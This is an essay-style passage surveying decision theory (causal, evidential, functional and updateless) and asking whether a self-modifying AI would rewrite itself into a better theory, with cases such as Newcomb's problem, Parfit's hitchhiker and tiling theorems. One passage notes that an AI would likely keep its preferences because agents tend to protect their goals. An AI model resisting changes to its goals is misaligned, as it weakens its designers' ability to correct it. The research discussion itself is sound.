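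These cases are weaker objections to FDT. An updateless agent gets the million from the transparent boxes, and it would always bet on the Yankees because that policy is more profitable.

Gallow suggests a different measure in *Riches and Rationality*, where the story's two-boxer comes to think that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they end up with. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty has still made herself $1,000 richer by choosing as she did, while a one-boxer who finds the million has passed up $1,000. Adam Bales argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the objection from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

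Yudkowsky and Soares object to the claim that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The claim could explain why a theory already known to be bad does well in one case, but it is not evidence against a new theory, because whether one-boxing is irrational is the point in dispute. They also ask readers to imagine learning that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory. Even a causal decision theorist should be delighted, they argue, since the daughter will get more of what she wants. If causal decision theory were correct, loving parents might have to hide the textbooks that teach it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that would be strange for the correct theory of rationality.

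### Theories that tell people to believe something else

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a correct theory could recommend its own replacement. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It is rational for the man to take the drug. His actions under its influence are still irrational, even though he is better off being in that state.

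Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory. He did not think this showed that the theory was false. He imagined that Satan makes belief in the correct theory of rationality, whichever it is, have bad effects by that theory's own standard. The correct theory would then imply that people should believe something else. Ethics has a more realistic example. Many philosophers think that people who constantly calculate how to do the most good end up doing less of it. If so, utilitarianism implies that they should decide in some other way, but few philosophers consider this a refutation of utilitarianism.

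The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects CDT, but he makes a similar point about self-modification. He argues that in the right circumstances, it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything. If a superintelligence will pay millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring that belief may be a good idea even though the belief is false. Carlsmith thinks anyone who argues from what an agent would turn itself into must therefore specify which changes count and in what circumstances.

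Yudkowsky and Soares try to connect the rewrite and the act with a puzzle from Parfit himself. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city for $1,000, payable once they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is safe, paying achieves nothing, so under CDT she would not pay. She therefore cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. People who would pay lose the equivalent of $10,990 on average, and people who would not pay lose $990,000. A causal decision theorist in the desert would gladly bind herself to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one were bound.

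Parfit did not accept this step. A self-interested traveller has good reason to become someone who keeps promises, but a theory on which she should always do what is best for herself still implies that paying the driver is irrational. Parfit did not consider this an objection to the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is, as far as they know, reflectively stable in fair problems. They can accept Parfit's Satan and Carlsmith's superintelligence as exceptions, because both respond to what people believe rather than to what they will do. The driver in the desert poses a fair problem, because she responds only to what the agent will do. So the first premise should be that the correct theory would recommend its own use *in fair problems*.

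But the two sides also disagree about which problems are fair. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that causal decision theorists will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He knows of no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does better. So the narrower premise is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already think the agent's choice matters to what is in the box.

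### Rational acts and well-designed agents

Schwarz distinguishes what it is rational to do in a given situation from what kind of agent an engineer should build if she wants it to do well over its whole life.

Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing, because a reliable blackmailer usually leaves refusers alone. Schwarz replies that this blackmailer has already struck, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

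Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who follow CDT do far better than those who follow FDT. But FDT's followers may do better over their whole lives, because they face fewer blackmailers. Schwarz accepts that an engineer should compare whole lives, but he doesn't think this settles what is rational for someone already facing the blackmailer.

He also argues that FDT is not just a theory about which dispositions to build. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, so under FDT he has children and is miserable. His own disposition could not have affected his father. A follower of FDT could answer that families who reason this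 way go on existing, which is what the man most wants. But a causal decision theorist in his position already exists and has the better life.

Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others, rather than an FDT agent. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and the agent values its copy's payoff as much as its own. If the copy cooperates, the two payoffs add up to 4 when the agent cooperates and 3 when it defects. If the copy defects, they add up to 3 and 2. The agent therefore cooperates under CDT whatever the copy does. Similarly, a CDT agent that hated giving in to blackmail strongly enough would refuse to pay.

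An AI might well keep such preferences, since agents tend to protect their goals. In Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent that cares only about money would remove a built-in refusal to pay. An agent whose dislike of giving in outweighed a $50 million loss would keep the refusal. But engineers who give an AI these preferences change what it wants as well as how it decides. The preferences also make no difference in Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes. He isn't worried because he thinks such situations hardly ever arise in a world like ours. They may be more common, though, for programs that others can copy and inspect.

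In an online discussion with Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, another participant drew a similar distinction between the claim that an act is rational only if it has the best expected effects and the procedure of always choosing such acts. People who accept the claim needn't follow the procedure or build it into an AI, because doing so may not have the best effects.

Bensinger replied that the procedure CDT recommends instead is a clumsy hybrid that still does worse than FDT, for example in Retro Blackmail. So even if CDT is only a standard for judging acts, it doesn't lead its followers to become the most successful kind of agent. This measures success by how much each kind of agent ends up with. But CDT counts only what the rewrite causes, and by that measure no available successor would have been better than the hybrid.

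Bensinger argued that the hybrid is arbitrary by imagining a woman who becomes a Son-of-CDT agent at 20. When she votes, she takes into account friends who came to think like her in the summer after her birthday, but not friends she grew up with. The other participant doubted that she would take either group into account, because changing herself would not change how her friends vote. This seems right unless her rewrite influenced them. The boundary depends on what the rewrite causes, which makes it less arbitrary than a birthday.

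The other participant conceded that CDT's advice to abandon CDT counts somewhat against it, but thought it a bigger flaw for a theory to recommend acts that are certain to make things worse. FDT recommends such an act in a case that the philosopher William MacAskill devised. A woman must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will kill her. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she expected the woman to take the right-hand box.

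FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb. People with that policy almost never find a bomb in the box, and they save $100 whenever they don't, so the policy is better unless the woman values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Abram Demski compared her to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then complains that it was a bad bet.

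Bensinger added that CDT's followers can't keep to the principle of never making things worse. If they could rewrite themselves before the prediction, they would become agents that take the bomb. The other participant thought this showed only that CDT is self-effacing. A third person suggested that no theory may be able to satisfy every principle people find attractive, just as Kenneth Arrow proved that no system of ranked voting can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. If CDT never makes things worse and an updateless theory is the better policy, the two sides may have nothing left to disagree about.

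### Objections that do not depend on rewriting

Carlsmith rejects CDT mainly because it compares acts using figures that the agent itself has no reason to believe. Consider the two identical AIs that can each send the other $1 million or keep $1,000. Suppose that one of them starts out 99% sure that its copy will keep the money. Under CDT, it values sending the million at $10,000 (a 1% chance of receiving $1 million). But if it sends the million, its copy certainly will too, so it should expect to receive $1 million. This objection doesn't depend on what an agent would turn itself into, and Carlsmith could make it equally well before or after the copying.

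Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint with a story about Death, who predicts perfectly where people will be and waits for them there. An agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. For $1, it can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and letting the coin decide would give it a 50% chance of surviving. An agent that follows CDT turns the coin down. It knows that Death will be waiting wherever it chooses to go, but it compares the cities as if Death's location did not depend on its choice. On that assumption, one of the cities offers at least a 50% chance of survival without the coin.

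According to Schwarz, most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets such cases wrong. But they can't answer this complaint by pointing out that a true theory may be self-effacing, because the complaint is about the act itself. If CDT is mistaken, these cases are better evidence of that than its advice to rewrite oneself.

### An AI that stops at Son-of-CDT

If causal decision theorists are right, the AI that rewrites itself at 7am makes no mistake and has nothing left to correct. It takes both boxes from the 6am predictor because the million was never available to it. On their view, if its successor later leaves $1,000 in a transparent box, that act is irrational, but it was still rational for the AI to become an agent that would do so, just as it is rational to take the drug in Parfit's example.

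If logical decision theorists are right, the AI has changed its behaviour without finding the flaw in its reasoning. It will keep making the old mistake whenever someone's prediction or decision matches its decision for reasons the rewrite did not cause.

The programmers' decision depends less on who is right, because they act before the AI does. If they write its code before either scan, even a programmer who accepts CDT can see that a program that takes one box from both predictors will win more than a CDT agent that corrects itself at 7am. She therefore has reason not to rely on the AI to correct itself.

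She would disagree with a logical decision theorist only about correlations that her own choice of code can't affect, such as those with distant civilisations. Bensinger's opponent also expected the rival theories to agree about most questions of AI design, except possibly acausal cooperation.

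## Do evidential and updateless agents correct themselves any better?

The AI in the earlier examples started with CDT and stopped at Son-of-CDT. If every starting theory led to the same successor, the designers' choice of starting theory would hardly matter.

An EDT agent edits itself differently from a CDT agent. When the AI can rewrite itself at 7am and plays Newcomb's problem at 9am against the 6am and 8am predictors, a CDT agent writes "two-box" for the 6am predictor and "one-box" for the 8am predictor. An EDT agent chooses each edit by what it would be evidence of. Both predictors are 99% accurate about the 9am program, so writing "one-box" for either predictor is strong evidence that that predictor's box is full. The EDT agent therefore writes "one-box" for both and averages $1,980,000, the same as an FDT agent.

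EDT also does better in Retro Blackmail. Accepting the rewrite that makes the agent refuse to pay is evidence that the virus is not out, because a reliable researcher will have foreseen the refusal and held the virus back. An EDT agent will therefore accept the rewrite, as long as it gets the offer before it learns whether the virus is out.

That proviso shows why EDT is not reflectively stable either. Suppose the 6am predictor uses transparent boxes, and by 7am the agent has looked and seen the million. Its rewrite can no longer give it evidence about what is in the box, so it writes "take both". If it had rewritten itself before looking, it would have written "leave the $1,000". A CDT agent corrects its behaviour only where its rewrite has effects, while an EDT agent does so only where the rewrite would be evidence about something it does not yet know.

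| Theory before the 7am rewrite | Scanned at 6am | Scanned at 8am | Scanned at 6am, million already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | one-box | two-box |
| EDT | one-box | one-box | two-box |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | one-box |

### A twin the agent cannot affect

Suppose two identical AIs on distant planets are each about to build a successor. Each successor will decide whether to pay $1 to send the other $10. Nothing passes between the planets except the money.

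An EDT parent expects its twin to build whatever it builds. Two cooperative successors would gain $9 each and two selfish ones would gain nothing, so it builds a cooperative successor, Son-of-EDT. A CDT parent assigns the same probability *q* to the other successor sending the money, whichever kind it builds itself. A cooperative successor is then worth 10*q* − 1 and a selfish one 10*q*, so it builds a selfish successor, Son-of-CDT. Even if the parents aren't exact twins, an EDT parent will build the cooperative successor if doing so raises its probability that the other parent will do the same by more than 10 percentage points.

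In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that Son-of-EDT is not simply an updateless version of EDT. The example uses the same payoffs but different correlations. Alice and Bob follow EDT, and Alice thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's. Each can deploy either a program that always defects or an updateless EDT program, which keeps its maker's original beliefs and bases its choice on what that choice is evidence of. Two of these updateless programs will almost certainly act alike.

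Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless program. If she deployed one too, it would value cooperating at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and defecting at about nothing, so it would cooperate. But Alice's choice of successor doesn't change her estimate of what Bob's successor will do. She expects the same income from Bob either way and saves $1 by deploying a program that defects, so she deploys that instead.

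Finnveden concludes that Son-of-EDT tries to benefit the agents its *parent* was correlated with at the time of the rewrite, not the agents it comes to resemble later. The argument depends on the agents being unable to observe or predict each other's choices. If Alice and Bob could each see which program the other had deployed, the updateless program would do much better than the defector.

Son-of-EDT would also have unusual reasons for helping people. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send one of the others $3. Alice thinks her choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob thinks his is evidence about Carol's, and Carol thinks hers is evidence about Alice's, but none of them thinks this holds in reverse. If Alice pays Bob, that suggests that Bob will pay Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she pays Carol, that suggests that Bob will pay Alice. With a correlation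 of one half, paying Carol is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice, so she helps the person whose choice is evidence about her own.

A successor built by Alice would therefore want to find out whose choices had been evidence about Alice's. It would have to ignore what Alice actually chose, because once that is known, nobody else's choice is evidence about it. Finnveden is not sure what algorithm would do this correctly.

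Self-modification may not remove every mistake that critics see in EDT. In the usual formulation of the smoking lesion case, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. If modifying itself to smoke would be equally strong evidence of the lesion, it will decline to do that too.

### CDT with different beliefs

A CDT agent could also come to one-box for the 6am predictor by changing its beliefs rather than its decision theory. In Neal's argument, it one-boxes if it thinks it may be a simulation that the predictor is running. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that a similar method works in a wide range of problems.

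They begin with a predictor who is only 75% accurate. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent then faces the choice once on heads and twice on tails. Thirding, one way to form beliefs about which of these positions the agent is in, gives each position a probability proportional to the expected number of copies of the agent there. The agent then thinks there is a one-third chance that it is the simulation, which is easily enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

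Cooper and colleagues extend thirding to cases where nobody runs a simulation. The agent gives some probability to being "in" a predictor or a twin, with a weight that depends on how strongly the other party's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. A policy π may involve chance, such as cooperating 88% of the time. They prove that CDT with these beliefs permits π exactly when no small shift of probability towards any action *a* would raise the expected utility judged in advance:

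∂E(U | π) / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action *a*

The best policy in advance always passes this test, since otherwise a small shift would improve on it.

The theorem requires that the other parties' behaviour change smoothly as the agent's policy changes and that, given their policies, they randomise independently each time they act. A predictor who empties the box if there is any chance of two-boxing violates the first condition. Cooper and colleagues prove that without smoothness, there are problems where CDT rules out the best policy whatever reasonable beliefs the agent holds. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

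Even when both conditions hold, CDT may also permit other policies. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora tends to act like Dorothea but is less decisive. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as a majority vote among three simulations of Dorothea, with Theodora following the result five times in six. The two choices involve six simulations in addition to the real Dorothea, so Dorothea believes with probability 6/7 that she is a simulation.

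CDT then permits three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| about 36% | 1.68 |
| about 88% | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to her and the middle one is the worst. CDT permits each of them because Dorothea sees no gain in deviating from whichever one she expects to follow. The theorem guarantees that CDT permits the best policy, but not that a CDT agent will choose it.

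The method also requires strange beliefs. Cooper and colleagues mention twins whose shoes are different colours. Dorothea can see that she is wearing her own shoes, which would normally settle that she is not Theodora, but the method works only if she still gives some probability to being Theodora.

A CDT agent that lacked these beliefs would not give them to itself if it chose its beliefs for their causal effects, just as it rejects an FDT successor. At 7am, it can foresee that the beliefs would make it one-box for the 6am predictor. By its present calculation, that would cost it $1,000 and could not affect what is in the box. It could acquire the beliefs only if it became convinced that they were true or if its designers built them in.

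Cooper and colleagues also judge policies in advance by EDT's standard rather than CDT's. The two standards differ when the prediction is made before the agent could commit to anything, for example when a predictor uses the agent's genes. So the theorem shows that CDT can match a rival's standard given the right beliefs, not that CDT alone would lead an agent to that standard.

### A small agent that chooses for a larger one

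Updateless agents seem to have less to correct, since they already follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $10. On tails, she gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. An updateless agent pays even if it did not bind itself beforehand.

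Being updateless about mathematics is harder. Suppose the predictor uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $10 if the digit is odd. Designers can't make the agent ignore the digit merely by withholding it, because the agent might calculate it while choosing its policy.

Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, proposed limiting the agent's computing power when it chooses a policy. An agent with too little power to work out the digit would treat odd and even as equally likely and choose to pay. It could still do harder calculations later, but only as inputs to the policy, which would specify what to do for each possible result. A single program can do the calculations and respond to the results, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a program. A logically updateless agent therefore uses limited computing power to choose the program it will run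 once it has more.

Garrabrant pointed out that this also describes a small agent that expects to grow and rewrites itself before it does, choosing a program called its "Son". He concluded that "Son of X" and "the logically updateless version of X" refer to the same thing whenever an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself.

If he is right, self-modifying AIs will tend to become updateless without anyone designing them to be. But the small agent still needs some theory X to choose the program, which Garrabrant called a free parameter. A small CDT agent and a small EDT agent will choose different programs for the 6am predictor, and both programs will be updateless in his sense.

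Garrabrant and Finnveden use "updateless" differently, which is why Garrabrant's conclusion seems to contradict Finnveden's claim that Son-of-EDT is not updateless EDT. In Garrabrant's account, the small agent decides once and considers what *its own* choice of program is evidence of. Finnveden's updateless program decides later, using its maker's beliefs, and considers what *the program's* choice is evidence of. The two accounts differ in Alice and Bob's case because their programs are correlated but their choices of program are not.

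Someone also has to decide how much thinking the small agent should do. Wei Dai warned that with too little, its probabilities may be so unreliable that it makes a terrible choice, while too much can weaken its position in bargaining. Garrabrant agreed that his proposal does not solve this, and planned to leave the amount of thinking as an adjustable setting and try to prove that the agent does well when the setting is high enough.

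### The cost of never changing

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents, argues that complete stability has a serious drawback. Building a successor means committing to a policy for the whole future. An agent that updates its beliefs will later judge policies by what it has learned, and it may foresee making judgements that it dislikes now. Soto holds that the agent can guarantee it will never want a different successor only if it always judges policies by its present prior, the beliefs it starts with, and never by what it learns later.

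A simple example from Finnveden shows why an EDT agent's present self might object. Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both benefit if whoever gains it helps the other. Once Alice learns that she has won, she loses this reason to help Bob. If she follows EDT, she may want to commit to helping him before she finds out, or even avoid finding out.

An updateless agent with a fixed prior still learns from evidence, except where its prior implies that ignoring the evidence earns more on average. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where the agent starts out considering every degree of bias equally likely and first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor bases her payment on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent uses them to estimate the bias and pays only if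 the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she bases her payment on what the agent would do across all the tosses it might have seen, the agent ignores the practice tosses and always pays.

An updateless agent can do badly when its prior is wrong about where ignoring the evidence is beneficial. Suppose an agent's prior gives 99% probability to a world where a benefactor pays $100 to any agent that would burn $10 in a world without a benefactor. There is no benefactor, and the agent eventually becomes certain of this. An ordinary agent would keep its $10, but a completely updateless one burns it, because by its original beliefs this policy is worth 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $10 = $98.90. For the same reason, it has no reason to rewrite itself, even though it knows everything the ordinary agent knows.

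In a discussion of Soto's view, someone replied that an updateless agent could always adopt the policy of updating if that looked best, so it should do at least as well as an agent that updates. Soto answered that this is true only when judged by the agent's prior. He argues that the world is too complicated for any prior to cover everything, especially when other agents are involved, and he thinks an agent will face situations its prior doesn't cover long before it knows enough to commit itself permanently. He says Yudkowsky is more optimistic and thinks superintelligences will very likely avoid such traps.

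Demski and colleagues see a particular problem for agents that are updateless about mathematics. Such agents could get their probabilities from logical induction, a promising method that Garrabrant and others developed for reasoning about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. These probabilities improve with thinking time, but the first ones can be nearly arbitrary, and so would be the judgements of an agent that bound itself to them. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as though it had updated whenever that is advantageous. They propose treating everything the agent believes at a given moment as its "observation", which a method devised by Sam Eisenstat makes possible. But they only conjecture that some further conditions on those beliefs would yield a workable updateless decision theory.

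Soto expects real agents to compromise between commitment and learning. A small, slow-learning part would set policies for a larger, faster part. The agent might pay in counterfactual muggings for a long time, until the slow part changed the policy. It would get some of the benefits of each approach but would not be completely stable. Soto believes no design can get the full benefits of both.

### When an agent can trust its successor

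Demski and colleagues have tried to prove that updateless agents are stable. By their definition, one agent trusts another, which may be the same AI at a different time, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had earlier studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem poses a problem for these agents, which is that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent therefore has trouble proving that a successor with the same system will reason soundly. Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents that reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle.

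Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version of Dai's updateless decision theory that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's payoff depends only on how it ends up behaving and not on whether it rewrote itself. For any policy that includes a rewrite, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without one and so has the same payoff. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

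The proof is short, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out every future response in one calculation. A useful theorem should apply to an agent that trusts its later choices without knowing what they will be.

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that its other self chooses green, it chooses red. An agent that might fail in this way has reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

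The second theorem assumes there are no such traps, meaning that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good to the agent. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But assuming there are no traps comes close to assuming that the agent's choices are good, and it does little to explain why the agent should trust them.

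The third theorem comes closer to explaining it. The agent knows that its later choice will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but need not know which action the rule will select. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent still has no strict preference for rewriting itself. They assume that each rewrite changes only the agent's response to one observation and triggers no further rewrites. They also use a detailed fairness assumption and a weaker form of the coordination assumption.

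Their strongest assumption is that the agent values its later best choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The anonymous *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption. If the agent may undervalue its later choice by up to ε, then no rewrite can look more than ε better to it. The rest of the document argues that a learning agent's average error can shrink to zero.

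Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski describes trying to strengthen them with Garrabrant's idea of having different instances of an updateless agent communicate.

These theorems are about agents that are already updateless, so they do not show that a CDT or EDT agent would become updateless. They also rule out only a strict preference for change, so an updateless agent might still accept a rewrite it considers exactly as good as staying the same.

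### More than one stable theory

None of the three theorems requires the agent's prior to be accurate. An agent that burns money for an imaginary benefactor can satisfy the first theorem just as a sensible agent can. Two updateless agents with different priors may each prefer their own policy to the other's and see no reason to switch.

A prior can even make an agent worse at learning from its mistakes. Yudkowsky has described a prior under which the longer a pattern has held, the less an agent expects it to continue. If such an agent's method failed every day for a year, the agent would take this as a sign that the method was about to work.

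Agents can also be stable without being updateless in Dai's sense. Son-of-CDT and everything it builds keep the policy that looked best at 7am, including the part of that policy that takes both boxes from the 6am predictor. Even an agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet can be stable, because it will choose "keep" over "replace" when deciding what to do with its rule.

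Demski and colleagues treat stability as a condition that a rational agent should meet. Accepting that condition gives a reason to reject CDT, but it doesn't determine which of the stable theories is right. An AI that changes its decision theory only when its current one recommends the change will stop at the first stable theory it reaches. Which theory that is depends on the decision theory, prior and knowledge the AI started with. To move past it, the AI would need some other reason to doubt a theory that recommends itself, such as a philosophical argument that the theory is wrong.

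## Could an AI correct its decision theory by doing philosophy?

People who abandon causal decision theory (CDT) tend to do so because an argument or example convinces them that it is wrong, and rarely because they have calculated that they would benefit. An AI might change its mind in the same way. The claim that a CDT agent gets no further than Son-of-CDT depends on the assumption that the agent uses only CDT to compare possible successors.

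Wei Dai would prefer an AI that compares decision theories by argument, as human philosophers do, and adopts the one with the best case. At 7am, a CDT agent declines to one-box for the 6am predictor because it calculates that one-boxing would cost it $1,000. Dai's AI would also ask whether this is the right calculation to make, and it might decide, as many philosophers have, that it is.

According to Dai, this works only if the AI reasons competently about decision theory and is motivated to follow its conclusions. Without that motivation, a CDT agent could write a strong defence of FDT and still refuse to become an FDT agent, because no argument can change the result of the 6am scan.

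A CDT agent might not even see a reason to look into the question. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) imagine a woman who faces a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. For $5 she can buy a book, brought by time machine from the year 10,000, that sets out the correct decision theory with arguments that would convince anyone. She will forget the book as soon as she has chosen. Judged by CDT alone, the best she can do after buying it is take both boxes, and judged by EDT alone, it is to take one. She could do either without paying $5, so neither theory recommends buying the book. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless not to buy it. They infer that, in at least one sense of "ought", what she ought to do depends on her doubts about which theory is right. An AI without such doubts would have no reason to buy the book.

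### Why a method might be easier to get right than a theory

Progress in decision theory has been slow, and Dai doubts that people will solve all the relevant problems before AI takes off. Even if someone produced a finished theory, he does not see how anyone could check it. Nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and such a definition could itself be flawed. Researchers might search for years without knowing whether they had missed a flaw.

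Someone asked Dai why people should trust an AI to remove its flaws if they could not verify that it was free of them. Dai guessed that correct metaphilosophy, meaning a correct understanding of what philosophy is and how to do it, has a wider basin of attraction than correct decision theory. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place, as rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. An AI with a slightly faulty way of arguing might notice the fault and repair it, and a few remaining errors would then matter less. But an AI that starts with CDT and judges only by CDT adopts Son-of-CDT and keeps it.

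Dai bases his case on humans. He thinks people clearly do not use a decision theory that would correct itself into the right one, but plausibly do have a way of doing philosophy that would. Humans are only one case, and nobody knows whether they will find the right theory, as philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969 without agreeing. But arguments have persuaded some people to switch theories, and a CDT agent left to choose its own replacement would not make such a switch.

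He also compares the task to factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than finding the factors by hand. The comparison supports working on the method, but it doesn't show that anyone could trust the result. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but there is no similar check for an answer in decision theory.

Dai distinguishes two ways to build such an AI. In a "black-box" design, the AI draws on the minds of human philosophers, and its builders don't need to understand what those philosophers are doing. In a "white-box" design, the builders understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Designs in between are possible, such as an AI that learns from philosophers guided by a partial theory of what they do. When someone asked Dai how to write "doing philosophy" into the last AI that humans will ever control, he said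 people are very far from understanding philosophy well enough.

Dai regards bad philosophy as a serious risk of his own proposal. He expects the AI to make subtler mistakes than arguing its way to CDT or Son-of-CDT, which does not especially worry him. For example, it might spend too long simulating an agent it is bargaining with, which would give that agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour. Any decision theory that people devise might contain such flaws, so Dai would not put superhuman amounts of computing power into any particular theory until a superhuman effort at philosophy had supported doing so.

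### The thousand-year computation

Yudkowsky took the opposite view in 2012. He had repeatedly objected to proposals that an AI should compute the answer to a philosophical question its designers could not answer. He did not rule this out in principle, but he thought it very unlikely that anyone could know a computation would output the right answer while having no idea how to reach that answer.

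His reason was that philosophical problems are hard in a different way from large calculations. An engineer who needs a more powerful computer already knows what it should calculate, whereas people do not know what procedure would correctly answer a philosophical question. If they did, they could probably find the answer with little computing power. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine someone announcing a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

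Dai asked how likely it was that one procedure could solve every philosophical problem. Without such a procedure, he did not see how people could solve enough of them in time, because each apparent step forward revealed more problems and nobody could be sure it was progress. Yudkowsky thought such a procedure very unlikely. But he added that a single procedure had turned out to answer all empirical questions, at least from a non-scientist's point of view, and that a great many confusions might have a compact solution.

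Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a white-box design, because a programmer who could write down how to settle Newcomb's problem could settle it herself by following those instructions. The objection is weaker against a black-box design, because people do philosophy without being able to say how, and a machine can pick up a skill that nobody can describe. The designers of such a machine would know that it argued as people do, but not that arguing this way leads to the truth. The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's alternative, in which people use the same method to solve the problem themselves. The main advantage of his alternative is that people can make their mistakes before a powerful AI acts on them.

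### Leaving the meaning of "if" to the designer

Christiano's indirect decision theory also relies on an answer that no one has yet worked out. The AI picks the act *a* with the highest expected U′(a), where U′(a) is the designer's verdict on *a* after idealised reflection. The AI takes this expectation over what the designer would conclude, without conditioning on the act, so the programmers do not have to choose what "if" means in "if the AI does *a*".

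Suppose such an AI is deciding at 7am what to write for the 6am predictor. Let *c* be its probability that the designer would come to count the correlation between the new program and the scan. In that case she would judge "one-box" to be better by $979,000, and otherwise she would judge it to be worse by $1,000. Then

E(U′(one-box)) − E(U′(two-box)) = *c* × $979,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000

This is positive whenever *c* is above 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. An AI that was 99% sure its designer would endorse CDT would still write "one-box", and would give 7am no special importance. The calculation assumes that the designer would measure success in the same dollars whichever theory she accepted.

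Christiano admits in his essay on Arbital that the proposal feels like a cheat, but he thinks the feeling is mistaken. The AI still has to be good at working out what different acts would lead to. The proposal only spares the AI's builders the risk of committing to one definition of "what an act would lead to" before they understand it.

He also argues that U′ is no harder to define than a utility function over whole worlds, and may be easier. A possible world is so large that someone might have to become a very different person before she could judge it. To judge an act, the designer would have to understand its consequences, but she would need to be only as wise as the AI. Her approval of a benefit that the AI could not foresee could not guide the AI's choice.

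He concedes that a real AI might have to be organised around maximising utility over outcomes. A superintelligence probably won't score every possible act and pick the best. For example, it has to decide what to think about, and its behaviour may come from many parts working together. If some parts still used ordinary causal calculations, the flaw could return. A part that chose which plans to consider might discard "one-box for the 6am predictor" before any other part worked out what the designer would think of it.

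### Is a decision theory more like a value or a belief?

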